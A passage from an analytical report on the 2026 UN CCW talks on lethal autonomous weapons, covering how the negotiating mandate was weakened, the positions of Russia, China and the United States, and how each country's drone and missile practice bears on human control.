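The reports attribute the blocked agenda to Russia alone. Diplomats told *The Guardian* that Russia was filibustering and not working in good faith, whereas American delegates were looking for a text everyone could accept. These diplomats were anonymous and may have wanted a treaty themselves, but a Reuters reporter also saw Russia repeatedly take the floor on the Friday with objections and minor amendments, according to The Straits Times' *Thorny UN talks on regulating 'killer robots' drag past deadline* (2026).

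Russia also made substantive arguments. Jurist reports that Russia considered existing humanitarian law sufficient and cited its 2024 working paper, in which it said the talks must balance humanitarian concerns against states' defence interests. Neither argument required going a week without an agenda.

### From "negotiate" to "elaborate"

The talks were due to end at 6 p.m. on Friday but continued until after 4 a.m. on Saturday. Løvold describes how the proposed mandate changed from Thursday onwards.

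| Time | Main wording | Løvold's explanation of the change |
|---|---|---|
| Early in the week | "Negotiate" a binding protocol by 2028 | A clear majority supported it |
| Thursday evening | "Consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate"; "instrument or instruments" as an alternative to "protocol" | The United States and Russia were "chipping away" at the text |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol", mainly to specify and codify existing law | Names no author |
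| Friday night | First a "protocol", then an "instrument" with binding and non-binding elements | The majority made concessions to win over Russia and the United States |
| About 2 a.m. on Saturday | "Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" | A further concession |
| By 3.30 a.m. | "Elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" | Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions" |

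Replacing "protocol" with "instrument" removed the commitment to a binding result, because a protocol would have been a treaty, while an instrument can also be a political declaration or a list of good practices. The phrase "prohibitions and restrictions" would have committed the group to forbidding or limiting something, even in a non-binding text. Without it, the group could fulfil its mandate by explaining how existing law applies.

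By the time Russia objected at 2 a.m., the proposal no longer promised a treaty, so a government that only wanted to avoid binding rules could have accepted it. If Løvold is right, Russia also opposed any commitment to prohibitions, even non-binding ones, and the word "negotiate" itself. Delegates said in the corridors that the head of the Russian delegation had no instructions from Moscow to agree to any negotiations. That may have been true, but claiming to have no instructions is also a useful tactic because it leaves the other side to make the concessions.

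The change from "negotiate" to "elaborate" matters less than the loss of "protocol". Governments have used "elaborate" in mandates for treaties. Russia sponsored General Assembly resolution 74/247 of 2019, which set up a committee to "elaborate" a convention on cybercrime, and the Assembly adopted that convention in 2024. Unlike a group whose mandate omits "protocol", the cybercrime committee knew from the start that it was writing a treaty.

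Løvold blames both Russia and the United States in the headline, but attributes the last two deletions only to Russia. None of the accounts identifies a specific phrase that the United States removed that night. Løvold concludes that both governments got what they wanted, but this is only partly true for the United States. It avoided a commitment to a treaty and kept the meetings to ten days a year. It had asked for five years and an explicitly non-binding text, but it got two years, and a binding protocol is still possible.

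Other sources confirm parts of this account. A draft that Reuters saw on Friday included a request for states to "progressively develop further rules and other possible measures", which is close to Løvold's description of that afternoon's text. A Brazilian diplomat told Politico that Ireland, Brazil, Belgium and Austria softened their positions in the final hours because they feared leaving with nothing. *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, also gives Russian opposition as the reason for the weaker outcome.

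Rauf also says that the phrase "prohibitions and restrictions" was deleted at Russia's insistence. He is the only other named source for that deletion, but Deen published his account three days after Løvold's article and does not explain how Rauf knew, so it may not be independent. Russia's role in preventing a negotiating mandate is therefore well supported, but the exact sequence of drafts is known mostly from Løvold's account.

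### China's part in the talks

Reporters wrote very little about China at the conference. *The Guardian*, as Bot Mutiny summarises it, listed China and Iran with European and NATO states that "expressed support or willingness for a new protocol". That description covers both governments that wanted a protocol and governments that would merely have accepted one, so China may have been in either group. The accounts mention no Chinese proposal for the mandate and attribute no deletions to China.

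China had been more reserved a few weeks earlier, when it abstained on a First Committee resolution calling on CCW parties to move to negotiations. The committee adopted the resolution on 29 October by 163 votes to 5, with 9 abstentions, according to 日本時事新聞. Russia and the United States voted against it, as did Belarus, Israel and North Korea.

China may have changed its mind, but the two positions are compatible. It has long said it wants a treaty in the CCW once conditions are ripe, and it would keep a veto there over the definition of the weapons. Because Russia openly opposed a negotiating mandate, China could also express willingness to negotiate with little risk of having to do so. A Chinese text or speech from the conference would be better evidence than one line in a newspaper's list.

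### The mandate for 2027 and 2028

The parties asked the expert group to write an instrument by consensus, without prejudging its nature. The group is to set out the principles and requirements of humanitarian law that apply to LAWS, and how states should put them into practice. It will also consider whether states need to codify the law and develop it further.

The group's report must recommend the instrument's legal nature and form, including whether the parties should adopt it as a binding protocol. The parties therefore postponed the question that had divided them all week. The group must adopt its report by consensus, so any one government can prevent it from recommending a protocol in 2028.

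The group will meet in Geneva from 1 to 5 March and from 30 August to 3 September 2027. Its chair will brief the parties at their annual meeting on 10 to 12 November, and the group will report to them in 2028. According to the conference papers, ten days of meetings will cost $348,700. The parties also agreed to add one full-time post to the convention's small support unit.

The new mandate goes further than the previous one, under which the group had to produce only "a set of elements of an instrument". The group now has to write the instrument itself, based on the elements it adopted in September and the conference formally endorsed. Delegates will start from a text that already calls for "control and human judgment". The reported arguments in November were about the instrument's legal form and whether it should contain prohibitions, so the conference is weak evidence of how much human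 control each government would accept.

The elements leave out much of what treaty supporters want. In a working paper for the conference, the ICRC pointed out that the group had restated general principles of humanitarian law without agreeing on specific prohibitions. The ICRC still wanted a protocol to include the bans it had proposed in 2021, on autonomous weapons that target people and on unpredictable ones. It said the ban on unpredictable weapons had wide support in the group, but the September text does not include it.

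Thöni nevertheless expected the group to discuss prohibitions. According to a Chinese-language report by the Russian state news agency Sputnik, Thöni said the next stage would clarify which weapons humanitarian law prohibits and which it permits subject to regulation. Prohibitions therefore remain on the agenda, even though the mandate no longer includes the words "prohibitions and restrictions". But a list of weapons that existing law already prohibits would be much easier for Russia to accept than a new ban.

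### Reactions to the outcome

The Swiss foreign ministry and Thöni called the decision a "significant step forward" after more than ten years of talks, and said the consensus rule had made an immediate treaty mandate impossible. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called it a "significant achievement" but conceded that it could be viewed positively or negatively, according to the Associated Press. One diplomat told Reuters that the military powers had obstructed a protocol but had not ruled it out, and that the new mandate was at least short.

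The ICRC regretted that the parties had not agreed on a "clear and immediate negotiation mandate", but it was somewhat encouraged that an overwhelming majority had spoken in favour of negotiations. Campaigners were more critical. Stop Killer Robots called the mandate "watered-down", and Beatrice Fihn, the founder of Lex International, said states were putting off the problem for another two years.

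The expert group has a more concrete task than before, as the Swiss say, but the critics are right that most states wanted much more. The Swiss argument about consensus is sound, but it also supports the campaigners' case for leaving the CCW, because the consensus rule will still apply in 2028. Løvold concluded that governments serious about a treaty must now pursue it elsewhere.

The usual precedent for negotiating outside the CCW is the Oslo Process, in which a group of states negotiated the 2008 ban on cluster munitions after CCW talks had stalled. Rauf thinks a similar process for autonomous weapons depends on whether the next two years in Geneva produce anything, and on whether treaty supporters are willing to negotiate elsewhere if they do not. The concessions on the last night suggest that several of them are reluctant. Brazil, one of the seven governments behind the one-year plan,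 had warned on Friday that a conference without any deal would be "terrible for the world".

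## Military practice and agreements outside the UN

Presidents Trump and Xi discussed human control of artificial intelligence in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, while delegates in Geneva were still arguing over the expert group's mandate. No known talks among the three governments, including that meeting, produced a published rule on conventional autonomous weapons. The weapons each country uses are better evidence of what its government will accept. In the best-documented cases a person still chooses the target, but Russian drone operators in Ukraine have chosen to attack civilians.

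This evidence is also limited, because outsiders can see where a drone struck but usually not whether a person or a program picked the target. Kania (2020) points out in *“AI Weapons” in Chinese Military Innovation* that nobody can tell from a weapon's appearance how autonomous it is, because the same aircraft may also fly by remote control.

### Biden and Xi on nuclear weapons

On 16 November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi met in Lima and agreed that people, not machines, must decide whether to use nuclear weapons. The two governments' separate accounts of the meeting, reprinted in Pekingnology's *Chinese, U.S. readouts of Xi-Biden meeting in Lima*, both contain the words "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". This shared wording makes the agreement the clearest understanding on human control between any two of the three governments. In the White House's *On the Record Press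 Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024), Biden's national security adviser said the two countries had never made this statement before.

The United States had already made the same promise on its own. Lawfare's *Too Much Too Soon* gives this as one reason an earlier American attempt to reach agreement with China on nuclear AI made little progress, since the United States presumably had little left to offer. The other was that the two governments had hardly talked about military AI.

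The Lima understanding covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons. It does not apply to conventional weapons or restrict software that warns or advises. If warning software mistook a satellite launch for an attack and a president ordered retaliation, the understanding would still have been followed, because a human made the decision.

The White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden’s Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024) added that both leaders wanted to develop military AI "in a prudent and responsible manner". China's account left this out. China probably did not object to the idea, because its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 had called for "a prudent and responsible attitude" to military AI, as quoted in the South China Morning Post's *Russia and China compare notes on ‘military use of artificial intelligence’*.

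Since then, Trump has rescinded the Biden-era framework that barred agencies from removing the human from presidential nuclear decisions, and in 2025 the United States voted against a General Assembly resolution on human control of nuclear command systems. Neither step cancels the understanding between Biden and Xi, but it was never a signed agreement, and Biden has left office.

### Trump and Xi in 2026

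Xi raised human control of AI with Trump at least twice in 2026. During a state visit to Washington in September, he called for AI to stay "under human control", while Trump resisted curbs, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026). Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents among the visit's results. The two armed forces also agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible.

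Such channels could help if a drone crossed a border by mistake and one government needed to tell the other quickly that nobody had ordered an attack. But the channels deal with accidents after they happen and place no limits on the drone. The Chinese list does not mention human control of weapons.

At the November meeting in Shenzhen, Xi said that the two countries should ensure "that AI always remains under human control", according to the Chinese government's account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) gives the phrase as "always under human control", the same words China used in 2022 to describe acceptable autonomous weapons. But Xi was talking about AI in general, and the Chinese account does not mention weapons or record that Trump agreed.

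Trump told reporters that he and Xi had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails", but gave no details. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) described the two leaders as far apart on global rules.

The next day Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent went much further, telling CNBC that the presidents had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes" (Reuters, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, AsiaOne, 2026). SI stands for "super intelligence", the Trump administration's preferred name for AI. The Chinese account of the meeting does not mention such an agreement.

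Bessent does not run American weapons policy, and he described the agreement in two different ways, though he may have been reporting what the two men said to each other. He first spoke of human involvement in "any" military decision. Taken literally, that would require a person to take part each time a weapon fires, which is stricter than the Pentagon's directive. Later in the same interview he said only that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". A general could satisfy that version by ordering an offensive and sending out a thousand drones to find their own targets.

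Thorbecke called the agreement "the lowest imaginable bar for cooperation", which fairly describes the narrower version but not the broader one. More than a week after the meeting, neither government had explained how the agreement would work, according to Udinmwen (2026) in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

American diplomats in Geneva were still opposing a commitment to a binding protocol on the Friday Bessent gave his interview. That opposition is compatible with a loosely described understanding with one rival, because the Pentagon remains free to interpret such an understanding. The United States had also told the First Committee a year earlier that it would gladly discuss military AI with other countries outside the UN.

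Yang reports in *‘Machine warfare is coming’* that Robin Geiss, the director of UNIDIR, told an audience at Tsinghua University in Beijing that a global convention on military AI was unrealistic for now. He proposed a moratorium on crossing critical technical thresholds, which scientists would define and which the United States and China should discuss. This would be more specific than a general promise of human involvement because it would name things that neither side may build. Each government would then need some way to check the other's software, which armies guard closely.

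### Russian-Chinese consultations

Russian and Chinese officials met in Beijing on 1 February 2024 to discuss military AI, including their military doctrines and the coordination of their work in the expert group. The meeting confirmed "the proximity of Russian and Chinese approaches", according to the Russian Foreign Ministry's *On Russian-Chinese consultations regarding the use of AI technologies* (2024).

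China described the meeting differently. The South China Morning Post noted that China's statement mentioned talks on outer space, biosecurity and artificial intelligence, but not the military use of AI. Russia may simply have been more eager than China to show that it had a partner.

TASS's *Russia, China hold consultations on military applications of AI* reports another round of consultations in Moscow on 20 November, apparently in 2025. If that year is right, they took place two weeks after Russia voted against the First Committee's resolution on autonomous weapons and China abstained.

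Russia and China agree that each state should choose its own methods of control and that the expert group is the right place for the talks. The consultations did not create this agreement, because Russia had argued for national discretion in 2018 and China in 2022, before the Beijing meeting. They also did not lead to identical positions in Geneva, where China defended the phrase "human judgment and control" in September 2026 and Russia did not. The two governments may have done little more than warn each other of objections in advance.

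### Russian drones in Ukraine

Many of the drones Russia uses in Ukraine are small first-person-view (FPV) aircraft, which an operator steers using live video from the drone's camera. Some trail a fibre-optic cable, which, unlike a radio signal, an enemy cannot jam. Gerald Mako, writing for the Lieber Institute, notes that the cable lets the operator keep real-time control and call off the attack even under intense electronic warfare.

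A cable-guided drone of this kind is not autonomous under any of the three governments' definitions. An operator looks at the target, decides to attack and can change the drone's course. This is more control than Russia asks for in its UN papers, which list the ability to intervene as one of eight possible means of control.

Russian operators have nevertheless used these drones to hunt civilians, a practice known as a "human safari". Mako writes that UN reports and Human Rights Watch investigations describe widespread and systematic attacks that spread terror, drive people from their homes, and may amount to crimes against humanity.

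According to Mako, short-range drones killed 577 civilians and injured 3,288 in 2025, 120 percent more casualties than in 2024. Mako does not name a source, but the figures appear to come from the UN's human rights monitors in Ukraine, who count only casualties they can verify, so the true total is probably higher. Mako gives the figures in a passage about Russian drones but does not say whether they include civilians hit by Ukrainian ones. The figures cover every kind of short-range drone, with or without software that helps to find targets, and do not separate deliberate attacks from mistakes.

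These attacks are a serious problem for the idea that human control protects civilians. An operator on a human safari has adequate information about the target and starts the attack with a positive action, meeting two of the three requirements Article 36 set in 2013. The third, accountability, is missing. Russia insists in its papers that a named official is responsible for each use of a weapon, and Mako says that Russian criminal law punishes violations of the law of war, but gives no example of Russia prosecuting a drone operator under it. Human control makes an attack more lawful only if the person in control, or someone with authority over them, wants to obey the law.

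Mako concludes instead that Russia's AI-assisted and semi-autonomous weapons are more likely to weaken compliance with the law than to improve it. The evidence for this is thinner, because the clearest abuses involve drones that people steer by hand, and these cases show little about what the software contributed. Those abuses are stronger evidence against Russia's claim that human oversight and good engineering are enough.

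Russian commanders still choose what a drone without a pilot looks for and where, so those who tolerate attacks on civilians could send one to search a town's streets for cars. This weakens an argument Russia could draw from the abuses, that such drones are better because they cannot hate anyone.

The software matters more in Russia's other drones. Mako says that machine vision helps them navigate and recognise targets, while a human commander still decides whether to attack. Outsiders would find this hard to verify. Terminal guidance, in which software steers the last part of the flight, can also leave an operator unable to stop an attack after choosing the target. If an operator marks a lorry and jamming then cuts the radio link, the drone can continue towards it even if children have just climbed down from it.

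### Chinese crewed and uncrewed systems

Much less is known about how the Chinese armed forces divide work between people and machines, and China has not fought a recent war in which others could observe this. In 2011 the People's Liberation Army's dictionary defined an "AI weapon" as one that uses AI to pursue, distinguish and destroy targets automatically. In 2020 Kania found no direct evidence that the army had formally fielded such a weapon, though several systems had similar capabilities. Kania warned that the army's real capabilities very likely exceeded what public sources showed.

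The air force was then exploring ways to pair crewed aircraft with drones. China had also reportedly converted older aircraft to fly by remote control or perhaps autonomously, possibly to overwhelm Taiwan's air defences in an invasion. The programmes have since advanced, and at a parade in Beijing in September 2025 China displayed uncrewed combat aircraft, including types that seem designed to fly alongside fighters. The parade did not show who approves the aircraft's shots.

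A pilot leading two such drones might choose each target, permit them to attack anything in a certain area, or be too busy flying to supervise them at all. All of these arrangements count as human-machine teaming. Kania notes that Chinese writers use their own terms, "human-machine collaboration" (人机协同) and "human-machine integration" (人机融合), and that the difference from the American term needs clarifying. "Integration" sounds like a closer relationship between human and machine than "collaboration", but it isn't clear from either term who decides to fire.

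Kania quotes a Chinese missile designer as saying that future cruise missiles would have "a very high level of AI and autonomy". The designer said commanders could control them in real time, use a fire-and-forget mode, or give them more tasks in flight. People would therefore have very different amounts of control over the same missile depending on the mode.

China wrote in its 2022 paper that people must be able to suspend an acceptable autonomous weapon at any time. Fire-and-forget mode would be hard to reconcile with that requirement. China could answer that a missile is not an autonomous weapon if a person has chosen its target. In August 2026, it worried that the expert group's definition might cover missiles.

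Kania knew of no Chinese counterpart to the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 and no public Chinese policy on testing autonomous weapons. The Chinese military may have internal rules, but without published ones, outsiders cannot compare a Chinese weapon with China's promises, even to the limited extent that the American directive allows for US weapons.

### Replicator

The Pentagon announced its Replicator programme in August 2023 and promised to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems within two years. One of the first weapons it chose was the Switchblade 600, a loitering munition. According to its maker, AeroVironment, the operator watches video from the munition, selects the target and can call off the attack shortly before impact.

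A weapon used in this way is semi-autonomous under the Pentagon's directive, because a person has selected the target. It flies itself much of the time, but the word "autonomous" in the programme's description does not mean that every weapon in it picks its own targets. However, the description comes from the manufacturer and is not evidence of how tired crews under fire use the munition.

The number of weapons each person controls may change the human role more than any one munition does. Replicator also included software to coordinate large groups of drones. One soldier cannot study forty targets at once, so the soldier would have to approve attacks in batches or let the software choose. The Pentagon's planned command for autonomous warfare would probably make this problem more common.

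The directive allows either solution, provided commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate" judgment. The Pentagon has repeatedly declined to discuss which autonomous weapons it has approved, so outsiders cannot know how its officials would judge the soldier with forty drones. American air defence systems such as Patriot are better-documented examples of people supervising very fast machines, and are central to the academic argument about what counts as normal control.

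### Makers' claims and advisory software

The use of weapons that pick their own targets has been difficult to document. In 2021 a UN panel suggested that Turkish-made Kargu-2 loitering munitions had "hunted down" retreating fighters in Libya without direct human control, and many news reports called this the first use of a killer robot. In *Prospects for the Global Governance of Autonomous Weapons*, Bode, Huelss and colleagues (2023) caution that nobody has verified whether the munitions were in a fully autonomous mode. The manufacturer's chief executive said the Kargu-2 could not select and attack a target unless an operator "pushes the button".

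Other companies have advertised the capability that the Turkish firm denied. In November 2019 the US defence secretary, Mark Esper, said Chinese manufacturers were selling drones in the Middle East that they advertised as capable of full autonomy, including targeted strikes. Kania thinks he may have been referring to a product made by the company Ziyan. A month earlier, Chinese diplomats had told the First Committee that a binding instrument was needed "to prevent automated killing by machines".

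Companies have reason to exaggerate autonomy when they seek buyers and to play it down when they are accused of unlawful killing. The advertisement therefore does not prove that the drone worked as promised, and the Turkish denial does not prove that the Kargu-2 needed an operator. Records from the weapons would settle the matter, but armies rarely publish them.

The expert group's definition of LAWS does not cover software that only advises, such as a program that sorts drone footage and gives an officer a list of suspected tanks, because it does not attack anything. The officer's control can still be weak. If the program offers thirty targets in ten minutes and the officer has no other information about them, the officer may use very little judgment in approving the list.

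Xi's call for human control of all AI would cover such a program, and so would Bessent's statement about "any" military decision, but the UN talks on LAWS do not. The presidents' language applies to more technology than the texts from Geneva but requires less of the people using it, because an officer who approves the whole list with one click has been involved in the decision.

### Whether practice sets the standard

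Bode and colleagues argue that armies are already deciding what counts as enough human control, long before diplomats agree on a rule. They compared the weapons that China, Russia and the United States are pursuing, and how each country has acted in the expert group. They consider these countries three of the largest developers of the technologies. Nadibaidze and Qiao-Franco, who studied the Russian and Chinese positions separately, are among the co-authors, so the comparison partly builds on the same research.

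As in Qiao-Franco and Bode's study of China, the method treats routine practices as a source of norms, which need not be laws. If armies keep using weapons that give an operator a few seconds to object, officers and engineers may come to regard this as normal, and designers will use it as the starting point for later weapons.

Designers make some of these choices when they write a target profile, the set of features a weapon looks for, such as a certain weight, sound or radar signature. A broad profile misses fewer tanks but is more likely to include tractors. Bode and colleagues point out that choosing how broad to make it is a judgment about acceptable risk, even if the engineers see it as a technical setting and never disclose it. Biased or incomplete data can also distort the profile. Designers also have to make assumptions about how much operators will trust the machine.

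The main evidence comes from earlier studies of air defence systems. Operators of these systems often choose from targets the system suggests, or have only a short time to veto an attack. They do less themselves than before, but their task is more complicated because they must understand a machine that does more. Bode and colleagues conclude that operators lack meaningful control because they do not understand well enough how the system reaches its decisions, do not know enough about the situation, and cannot properly question the system's suggestions. One example is the Patriot crew that shot down a British jet in 2003.

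Diplomats use weapons that armies already have as an argument against stricter standards of human control. American papers cite Phalanx, Aegis and Patriot as reasons not to require manual control, and Russia wants to leave existing highly automated systems out of the talks. In September 2026 Singapore objected to a stricter duty to intervene, arguing that nobody could meet it in air defence.

It is harder to show that low human control in air defence will become the norm for other weapons. Guns that fire at incoming missiles have unusually little time to do so, and often few civilians are nearby. States can accept a special rule for these guns without accepting it for a drone that searches villages. An army may also use a weapon out of necessity without thinking it sets a good example. To prove the broader claim, researchers would need to find officers or governments citing air defence to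 justify looser control over attacks on ground targets.

Rules can also come before practice. The Pentagon issued its directive in 2012, before most of the drones it now buys existed, and states banned blinding lasers before armies had used them widely. Bode and colleagues want states to write rules soon because they think military practice will otherwise set the standard. They consider an agreement outside the CCW worthwhile even if China, Russia and the United States refuse to join.
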